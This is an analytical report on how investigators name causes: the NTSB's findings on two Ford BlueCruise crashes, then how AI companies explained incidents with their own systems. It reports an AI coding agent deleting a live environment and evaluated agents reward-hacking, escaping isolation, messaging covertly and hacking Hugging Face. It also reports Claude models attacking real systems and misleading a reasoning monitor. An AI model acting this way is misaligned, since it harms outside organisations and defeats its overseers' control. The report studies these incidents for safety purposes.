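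By 0.4 seconds before impact, the confidence threshold hardly mattered. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to reach full force, as the Board assumes elsewhere in its report, the Ford would have braked hard for the remaining 0.2 seconds and slowed by about 4 mph. The system had to recognise the Elantra much earlier to make much difference.

Nobody knows whether or when the San Antonio car's sensors detected the Honda, because its BlueCruise computer recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power, but its hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived. The investigators had to rely on the airbag module, which recorded that the AEB was on and had not called for braking. The Philadelphia car's airbag module recorded the same.

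BlueCruise also uses adaptive cruise control, which slows the car for traffic ahead. Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph, to avoid sudden braking for signs and overpasses. (Automotive Dive gives the threshold as 62 mph, citing NHTSA.) Both Fords were going faster than that, so the AEB was the only system that could have braked for the stopped cars. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the speed threshold. In its San Antonio statement, the Board wrote of the automation's "inability" to detect and respond, which is an odd word for something that Ford's engineers had partly chosen, even if their reason was respectable.

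### Why the failure was "not unexpected"

The NTSB compared the crashes with the tests that safety organisations were using when Ford built the cars. These organisations included the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, and Euro NCAP, a European consumer testing programme. The NTSB did not examine whether camera-and-radar systems of this generation can recognise a stopped car at night at 70 mph.

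| Test, crash or rule | Speed towards a stopped vehicle (mph) |
|---|---|
| AEB tests by NHTSA and the IIHS | Up to 25 |
| NHTSA's collision warning test | Up to 45 |
| Euro NCAP's tests | Up to about 50 |
| New US standard: the car must avoid the collision | Up to 62 |
| Philadelphia crash | 72.4 |
| San Antonio crash | 74.7 |
| New US standard: the AEB must at least activate | Up to about 90 |

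The Mach-E performed well in these tests, but they were all run at speeds much lower than those in the crashes. The Board concluded that the systems' failure to respond effectively was "not unexpected".

This is weak evidence about what the cars could do, since the limits of a test show only what the testers tried. Euro NCAP now tests how cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at up to about 81 mph. Ford's representatives gave the Board better evidence when they said they would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary car at high speed and at night.

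The owner's manual gave drivers reason to expect more from the AEB. According to the manual, it could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, although it might perform worse at night. The Board called this information "somewhat conflicting" and thought it unclear whether anyone should have expected the systems to act in time.

In San Antonio, the Board called the system's failure to act on the obstacle "not unexpected" but still named it a contributing factor. This is better than counting a failure to act as a cause only when people expected the system to act, because a predictable failure can still determine whether the result is a near miss or a death. Under that narrower rule, which is close to the Board's reasoning after the 2016 crash in Williston, neither Ford crash's statement of cause should mention the missed obstacle.

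### How much braking would have helped

In May 2024, two months after the Philadelphia crash, NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, the first binding American standard for AEB. According to the NTSB, new cars and other light vehicles will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the AEB must activate, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the vehicle. The requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires most manufacturers to comply by 1 September 2029, and small-volume manufacturers by 1 September 2030.

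The standard may change before then. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, a court challenge has been on hold since February 2025 while the Department of Transportation reviews the rule. In March 2026, the department told the court that it was preparing a proposal to amend parts of the rule. The 2029 deadline remained in place.

The Board used the standard to estimate what a better AEB might have done in San Antonio. A car that can brake at 1 g, as a car like the Mach-E typically can on a dry, level road, needs about 45 metres to stop from 62 mph, including the five or six metres it covers before the brakes reach full force. The Board estimated that if the San Antonio car had started braking about 45 metres from the Honda while travelling at 74 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph.

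It may seem surprising that a car going only 12 mph faster would still be moving at 39 mph where the slower one had stopped. But braking over a fixed distance removes a fixed amount of energy, and a car's energy rises with the square of its speed. Leaving aside the moment the brakes take to build up, the impact speed is

**√(74² − 62²) = √1,632 ≈ 40 mph**

which is close to the Board's figure.

The Board then cited a study of American crash data by Doecke and colleagues. They estimated that the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. By this estimate, an AEB that failed to prevent the collision could still have saved the other driver's life, as in one version of the invented crash.

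The estimate depends on the AEB starting to brake 45 metres away, which the standard doesn't require at 74 mph. A system that braked for only the last few metres would also comply, and the Board called the benefit "speculative" for this reason. The injury figures are also averages and may not fit this crash, because the Honda was 25 years old and the front of the Ford went partly underneath it.

The same calculation for Philadelphia gives an impact speed of about 37 mph. The injury figures are less useful there, because one victim was standing in the road and the other was half out of his car. But hitting the Elantra at half the speed would have given both men a better chance of surviving. The physics is no reason to call the missed obstacle a factor in San Antonio but not in Philadelphia.

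### Why only one statement includes it

The Board did not explain the difference. The Philadelphia driver had broken more rules, and this may have made the AEB seem less of a cause to the Board's members, as in the example of the missing pens. She was drunk, probably using her phone, and speeding through roadworks. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending. The San Antonio driver was sober and only about 5 mph over the limit. His last three looks at the screen were each shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices.

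Alcohol would still be a poor reason not to name the AEB as a cause, because AEB is meant for drivers who fail to brake. The NTSB did warn that drivers should not rely on such systems to make up for impairment, but the warning also covered distraction, and the San Antonio driver was distracted.

Speeding is a better explanation. The Board believed the Philadelphia car's systems would have had a better chance at the 45 mph limit, so it could have treated the missed obstacle as a result of the driver's speed, which it had already listed. That reasoning does not work for San Antonio, where a driver at the 70 mph limit would still have been going too fast for the system.

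Besides her speed, the Board also named Ford's speed management system, which reads speed limits and adjusts the cruising speed. The investigators inferred that the system was off, because the car was travelling more than 20 mph over the limit, which the system does not allow. If it had been on, she could still have set it to 65 mph. As the Board acknowledged, the system would have helped only if it had been on and had allowed a smaller margin over the limit. The argument that the system's shortcomings caused the crash therefore depends on two changes, so it is no simpler than the argument about the AEB. The Board may have preferred it because the system was already in the car and Ford could restrict it with software, whereas Ford said that nobody could expect current sensors to recognise a stopped car in those conditions. If so, the Board did not apply the same preference to the San Antonio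 crash.

Another possible reason is the Genesis, which had been ahead of the Ford in the same lane. The investigators could not tell how long it had hidden the Elantra, so they may have doubted that any AEB could have reacted in time. By two seconds before impact, however, the Genesis had moved into the next lane and passed the Elantra, which was then about 64 metres from the Ford. A better system would have had about 0.6 seconds to recognise the Elantra and still start braking at 45 metres, which would have been difficult but probably not impossible.

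The Board had a record of the sensors missing the obstacle in the Philadelphia crash but not in the San Antonio crash, so a lack of evidence can't be the reason.

Speeding is the explanation that fits best, but two crashes are too few to confirm it. The crashes also differed in the driver's sobriety, the type of distraction, the speed limit, the traffic ahead and the data available, and any of these could have affected the wording. The same Board adopted both statements on the same day, so it may have wanted to emphasise a different lesson in each. To test the explanation properly, researchers could give several groups of investigators case files that differ in only one fact, such as the driver's blood alcohol, and compare the statements they write.

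NHTSA, which did not have to write a separate statement for each crash, described the two fatal collisions together in one sentence when it moved its BlueCruise inquiry to a more detailed stage in January 2025. According to IoT World Today's *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech*, the agency concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions and in several similar near misses. It had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents involving BlueCruise cars and comparable Fords.

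NHTSA was looking for a defect in a whole car model, so one driver's drinking mattered less than a pattern across many drivers. By June 2025, it knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, two of them fatal (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025). The agency's conclusion was cautious, but Automotive Dive reported that the agency had determined that the performance of Ford's safety systems was "to blame".

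### What the Board asked for

The NTSB issued six new recommendations and repeated an older one. The table sorts them by the gap they address and by what the Board concluded about that gap.

| Gap | Place in the Board's conclusions | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| The automation could not detect and respond to a stopped car | Contributing factor in San Antonio; finding only for Philadelphia | Department of Transportation, through guidelines on "known system limitations" |
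| Speed management was optional and allowed a wide margin | Contributing factor in Philadelphia | Ford; Department of Transportation |
| No system prevented a drunk person from driving | Her impairment is in the probable cause for Philadelphia | NHTSA, in a request first made in 2022 |
| The driver monitor accepted brief glances and missed a phone in the line of sight | Findings only, although both probable causes mention distraction | Ford; NHTSA |
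| Drivers could switch off the AEB while using BlueCruise | Finding only; the AEB was on in both crashes | Ford; Department of Transportation |
| BlueCruise allowed up to 113 mph with hands on the wheel | "Not a factor" in either crash | Department of Transportation, through guidelines on maximum speeds |
| Cars did not reliably record automation data or report crashes to the manufacturer | Findings only; could not have caused either crash | NHTSA |

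What the Board named as a cause is a poor guide to whom it asked to act. Besides its requests on maximum speeds and data recording, the Board asked Ford to make BlueCruise work only when the AEB is on. The AEB had been on in both crashes, so this rule would have changed nothing in San Antonio or Philadelphia. The Board justified it as protection for other drivers, since switching off the AEB removes a safeguard when people may be paying less attention.

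The benefit may be small, because the AEB comes back on whenever the driver restarts the car. Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that BlueCruise versions 1.4 and later work only when the AEB is on. The two Mach-Es were running version 1.0.

By contrast, the Board did not ask Ford to make its cars better at detecting stopped vehicles, although it had named that failure in the San Antonio statement. The most likely reason is the new AEB standard, which the Board said "addressed" the circumstances of both crashes. That description is generous, because at 74 mph the standard would require the AEB to activate but not to slow the car by any particular amount. Most manufacturers also won't have to comply until 2029, and the Department of Transportation may amend the standard before then.

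The request on speed management could help indirectly by keeping cars at speeds where their sensors work. It would do little on a road like the one in San Antonio, where the limit was 70 mph, unless Ford read the Board's reference to the system's "operational capabilities" as a reason to cap speed below the limit. Both requests to Ford also apply only to new vehicles, so they would not change existing cars like the two Mach-Es.

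So the Board can call a gap a contributing factor without asking the manufacturer to fix it. Because the Board wrote one list of recommendations for both crashes, the list doesn't show whether naming the missed obstacle in Philadelphia as well would have led to a stronger request.

### Ford's response

When the Board announced its conclusions, Ford's spokesperson Amy Mast thanked it for an investigation that "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". She called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents" and promised that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. Noble also reported Ford's position that the functionality of the AEB and the intelligent cruise control, Ford's speed management system, had not been found to be a factor in either crash.

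The Board's statements contradict both parts of that position. It named the AEB's inability to detect and respond as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, and Ford's inadequate integration of speed management in the Philadelphia crash. Ford may have meant only that both systems worked as designed. That claim is consistent with the available data and resembles NHTSA's reasoning when it closed its first Autopilot inquiry.

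Mast's remark about alcohol is accurate for Philadelphia. But in San Antonio, it was the man in the stopped car who had been drinking, and the Board said only that his impairment could have contributed. Ford also said that drivers cannot use BlueCruise above 80 mph. This is true of the hands-free mode, but when a driver accelerates past 80, the car switches to the mode that requires hands on the wheel, which works up to 113 mph.

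The NTSB's press release was selective too. Its headline was about overreliance on automation, which appears in both probable causes, and did not mention the missed obstacle. Someone who read only Ford's statement would look for a remedy in drink-driving laws, while someone who read only the NTSB's headline would look for better driver monitoring. A reader of NHTSA's conclusion would naturally focus on the sensors.

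The NTSB (2026) sent its report to the Secretary of Transportation on 14 April. No formal reply from Ford seems to have been made public by early December. Dnistran reported in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that version 1.4 was still the latest then. Levin reported in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford will introduce a second generation of BlueCruise on a new electric pickup, using hardware and software it developed itself. The system is meant to handle interchanges, merges and splits between one highway ramp and another under the driver's supervision. New hardware would give Ford a chance to detect stopped cars better, and Ford may already plan to, but none of the Board's requests to the company requires it.

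## How do AI companies name the cause when their own systems do damage?

The NTSB published its own account of Ford's two crashes, separate from anything Ford said. Companies that build or run AI models seldom face an outside account like that. When a model deletes a working system or starts posting propaganda, the company usually investigates itself, chooses how to describe the cause and decides how much to publish. It often has a product to protect as well. Amazon, xAI and OpenAI have all explained failures this way since 2025. They also announced some of the changes they made afterwards, so readers can compare the cause each company named with the fixes it announced.

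### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was down for 13 hours. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change the system. (An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line.) The newspaper had four sources, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. In the account repeated in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

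Amazon replied the next day with a statement blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with an engineer working by hand. It told reporters that AI's involvement was a "coincidence".

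Amazon is right that misconfigured access controls helped cause Kiro's deletion of the environment. Hart (2026) explains in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but this time the agent had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, so the misconfiguration was a but-for cause.

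Amazon argues that another tool *could* have done the same damage, but that doesn't rule out Kiro as a cause. Amazon would have to show that another tool, or the engineer, *would* have done it. In the invented crash, any car on the motorway could have hit the broken-down one, but that doesn't stop the car that hit it from being a cause. If the *Financial Times*'s sources are right, Kiro deleted a live environment in order to change it, a drastic choice that few engineers would have made by hand. Amazon reviews such events internally, in a process it calls Correction of Error, but it has not published its review of this one, so outsiders can't check.

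The label "user error" also suits a company that sells Kiro to other businesses. It blames the nearest human for the failure, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict, although here the user worked for the company that made the tool.

Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to production (the live systems that customers rely on). Peer review helps guard against both careless engineers and overconfident agents. The words "user error" alone would suggest retraining the engineer, but they did not stop Amazon from fixing the system around the user. The second half of the label, about access controls, led directly to that fix.

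But Amazon mentioned no change to Kiro, though it may have made some without announcing them. Peer review inside Amazon doesn't protect outside customers whose engineers give the agent broad permissions. Those customers would benefit if Kiro had to ask before deleting anything. A company that has concluded the cause was "not AI" has less reason to look for this kind of fix. If the label did harm, this is the most plausible way, but there is no public evidence that it did.

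The question of wording came up again in March 2026, after more outages at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, somebody removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The deletion doesn't prove that the reference was correct. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it. According to the company, engineers had made a "user error", and Amazon's systems had let its effects spread too far. This explanation is better than the one about Kiro because it includes Amazon's failure to contain the error as well as the error itself.

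### xAI's "unauthorised modification"

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people had asked about something else. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said it had found an "unauthorised modification" to the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions sent to a chatbot with each user's question. The modification directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its policies and "core values", but did not identify the person responsible.

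People most readily pick out actions that break a rule as causes, and an unauthorised change is such an action. xAI's failure to prevent the change is less conspicuous. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company had a review process for changes to the prompt, but the person who made this one got round it.

xAI's repairs dealt with the omission. It promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on each change. The last two measures go further than the label. They would help to expose a harmful instruction even if a manager had approved it, whereas "unauthorised" implies that the trouble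 lay only in the lack of approval.

This was the second such explanation in about three months. In February 2025 Grok had briefly censored certain sources, and xAI blamed that change on a former OpenAI employee, as The Decoder reported. Any changes xAI made to its review process in February did not stop somebody from bypassing it in May. This gives some support to the view that an organisation that finds a culprit may leave the underlying weakness unfixed. But xAI used nearly the same label both times and announced far more extensive repairs the second time, so the label can't account for the difference. The second episode was more embarrassing and harder to dismiss as a one-off, which may better explain the larger response.

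### What OpenAI called the drivers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability. Trying to pass the test, the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI published far more about this than Amazon or xAI had about their failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a summary of a longer technical report that came out on the same day, 26 August. There is no single statement of cause in the summary. OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers wanted, and says that they "contributed":

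- **Reward hacking:** agents tried to score well by means the designers of the test had not intended, such as looking for the answers online.
- **Persistence:** agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.
- **Unauthorised communication:** agents that were supposed to work alone shared discoveries on an improvised message board.
- **Borrowed goals:** agents took on aims and instructions from one another.

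OpenAI seems to rank causes when it calls reward hacking "a primary driver" and persistence "another key driver". But it also writes that the incident was "primarily driven" by the unreleased model, and also that it was "primarily driven" by agents that used an enormous amount of reasoning effort. These statements can all be true, since the agents that reasoned longest may also have cheated most. Unlike the NTSB's readers, OpenAI's readers have no convention for ranking these terms.

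The best numbers concern persistence. The ExploitGym test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% came from those 198. If both figures are right, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. The unsolved tasks very likely had something to do with what followed.

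The figures do not show whether the fault lay with the agents or the tasks. OpenAI classified this finding as misalignment because the agents should have stopped. But people chose the tasks, and the test's creators have said that some may be impossible. An investigator who started from the test instead of the model might have named the inclusion of impossible tasks as the cause and recommended removing them.

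OpenAI's remedy is to train models to recognise a broken or impossible task, then ask for clarification or stop. This is probably better than cleaning up the test, because customers will also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it, and a cleaner test would have left the agents just as persistent.

### The warnings and the restart

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alarm traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's shorter summary leaves this episode out.

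On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the security holes it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although colleagues had seen both. The agents had a new board running by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

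OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. It also assumes that somebody would have acted on the alert, but when an alert reached the right people on 27 June, they let the run continue. The missing monitoring therefore meets ICAO's definition of a contributing factor, because monitoring would have made the break-in less likely, but it passes the but-for test only if the staff would have reacted differently the second time. The restart passes that test more easily, because the agents in the evaluations could not have attacked anyone on 11 July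 if OpenAI had kept the evaluations switched off until somebody had worked out what the message board was for.

OpenAI labelled these conditions as follows.

| What went wrong | OpenAI's label | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated on their tasks | "A primary driver" | More training against cheating |
| Agents did not give up on tasks that seemed impossible | "Another key driver" | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
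| Agents communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals | Patterns that "contributed" | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Safeguards and reasoning monitors did not cover these evaluations | "Another factor" | Compulsory monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation |
| Staff did not escalate or respond properly to early warnings | "Also contributed" | Clearer rules on when to escalate and who must respond |
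| OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July | None of its own | Clearer rules on who can approve a restart |

OpenAI accepted that its own omissions were among the causes, which Amazon did not do over Kiro. However, OpenAI's summary says the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report says they "could have". The technical report also attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, none of which is a decision by a person. OpenAI uses "root cause" to mean the cause of the models' behaviour. It was still reviewing separately how its staff had handled the warnings.

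OpenAI's firmest commitments address items near the bottom of the table, whereas the top items would be expected to receive them if these labels decided what got fixed. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The work on reward hacking and persistence is more open-ended, because OpenAI can order its staff to switch on a monitor but can't order a model to stop cheating. The Swedish investigators whom Lundberg and colleagues interviewed similarly said they leaned towards remedies that were easy to make concrete.

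Public embarrassment and the prospect of an even more capable model probably did more to prompt these repairs than any choice of words. OpenAI also paused some of its training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold in late August.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let outsiders look at part of the evidence. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR (2026), they went to form their own understanding of the models' behaviour and took no payment from OpenAI.

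The investigators' evidence was detailed but limited. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done, with the agents' full written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents most often said they joined to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

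OpenAI's label, "looking up solutions online", is incomplete, because many of the agents already had the answers, having cheated within hours. They carried on because they had read about the test and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI also reports this mistake. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped these agents from trying to disguise a cheat they had already completed.

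The agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded OpenAI's planned repairs, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. It also excluded the episodes that began in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Nearly all of the data came from that week. The evaluations resumed on its first day, so the advice of 27 June and most of what led to the restart came before the period studied.

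Under the terms they accepted, the only independent investigators were bound to find their causes in the agents, just as an NTSB team would be bound to find them in a car's software if it could study the software but not interview anyone at Ford. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts what OpenAI wrote about its staff.

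A few weeks earlier, after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in, METR had called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. An earlier METR report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive anyone. METR then wanted them to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned measures would deal with the root causes. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the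 training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Six days at OpenAI fell well short of covering METR's list of questions, and the agreement ruled out the one about planned measures. But the list has its own stop rule, because it mostly uses "root cause" to mean whatever in a model's training produced the behaviour. An investigator could answer most of the questions without learning why staff let the June run continue or who approved the July restart.

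### "Going rogue"

Many people first read about the break-in under headlines such as *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026). Ranjit Singh, who co-wrote a study of how people oversee AI agents, argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) that "went rogue" treats the agents' autonomy as the cause of the breach and so obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. This is the moral crumple zone in reverse, because the machine is blamed and the people who ran it are overlooked.

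Singh is most interested in the restart. A researcher reading an agent's record sees odd behaviour by a model, security staff get an alert about suspicious use of a password, and an engineer notices that a service has gone down. Each treats the same incident as a different problem with a different fix. OpenAI's responders repaired the service, and the fact that it worked again seemed reason enough to carry on. Singh compares this to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers repeatedly judged a known fault to be manageable until it had become normal. He wants a safety team that sees the findings of both the researchers and the security staff and can refuse a restart, and he wants the company to record its reasons.

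Singh's criticism applies better to the headlines than to OpenAI, whose report is his source for the warnings and the restart. The press was also covering both by the end of August, in articles such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which begins with the company's failure to act. Still, OpenAI did not publish its reasons for the restart, and the outside investigators had no remit to ask for them. Singh also points out that METR admitted that concern about future invitations from developers influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. An accident investigator whom Congress has empowered to open a case does not have to worry about being invited back.

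### When a missing safeguard hides a fault in the model

Others have the opposite worry, that a company that blames a weak test environment can repair it and keep a model that will do the same thing the next time a barrier fails. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the affair, mockingly compares those who see only engineering failures to people who think it obvious that dragons will burn the town down unless someone chains them properly.

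The label matters because the possible repairs differ so much. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately escaping oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

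Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic judged this to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements at face value.

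In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the model to continue. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

The new label came from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted each model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it still attacked. The experiments carried out the but-for test directly, which crash investigators cannot do with a real crash.

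The results differed by model. Claude Mythos 5 had put malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems had installed it. In the reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had given permission. A third model had called off its attack on realising that the target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns. The same misconfiguration had exposed at least two different faults in the models, and giving the cause only as "operational failure" would have missed both.

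Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned, so the July label was not false. But a company that named only the missing safeguard as the cause might have installed the wrong kind of monitor and thought itself protected. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Its monitors that block actions as they happen did better.

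After changing the label, Anthropic added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve without going out of bounds. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The lower rate is still high, and Anthropic is cautious about how far simulations predict real behaviour.

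It also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem. A developer can apparently make a model behave better without knowing where the fault came from, whereas Ohno needed to know about the missing strainer before he could stop his machine from breaking down.

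METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too, on better terms than it had at OpenAI. Anthropic gave it an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. No findings seem to have been published by early December. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was separate and much more limited. It relied only on a document that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

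The strongest evidence against blaming the configuration comes from tests that were configured correctly. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. This protects outsiders from the institute's tests, but it does not change how the model behaves when someone else gives it internet access.

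## How do evaluators decide which step made an AI agent fail?

Anthropic found the faults in its models by restarting them partway through a recorded run with different evidence. But people who test AI agents often have only a log of what each agent wrote and did, and a result they know is wrong. Failure attribution means identifying which agent, step or component made the run fail. Developers use the answer to decide what to repair, such as a prompt, a tool, the model's training or the test itself.

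### A planner, a coder and a verifier

Suppose a shop asks a team of three AI agents to email a discount code to everyone who joined its mailing list before 3 March. The log has five steps:

1. The shop's owner sets the task and gives the date.
2. The planner tells the coder to select everyone who joined before 3 May.
3. The coder writes a program that uses 3 May.
4. The verifier runs the program on a test list, sees no errors and approves it.
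5. The program emails the code, and 2,000 people who joined too late receive it.

Only the right people would have received the code if the planner had copied the date correctly, if the coder had compared the planner's date with the owner's, or if the verifier had made that comparison and sent the program back. All three agents' steps pass the but-for test, so an evaluator who wants to name a single step needs a rule for choosing among them.

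The best-known rule comes from Who&When, a set of failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). A step is a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one is the answer. Let Z(t) be the outcome after someone corrects step t, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Then

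**decisive step = min{t : Z(t) = 0}**

In the example, Z(2), Z(3) and Z(4) are all 0, so the decisive step is 2 and the planner is the responsible agent.

This is a stop rule, and it is nearly the opposite of the one in NHTSA's crash survey, where the "critical reason" was often the last thing to go wrong. There is a good case for choosing the first error, because the coder followed the planner's instructions exactly and a correct plan would have made the work that followed unnecessary.

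A developer who followed the rule would repair the planner, perhaps by instructing it to copy dates exactly. One who looked for the easiest dependable fix might instead make the verifier compare every date in the program with the owner's request. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the planner gets a date wrong in 20 and the coder introduces a wrong date in another 10. Even a perfect repair to the planner leaves 10 failures. A check that catches nine in ten wrong dates, whichever component introduced them, leaves about 3.

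Fixing the planner would be better if it misread requests in many different ways, because a date check would not catch a wrong product or mailing list. The developer can't tell from one failed run which situation applies.

### How people labelled the failures

Who&When contains 184 logs of agents answering general questions that required several steps, such as searching the web. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand.

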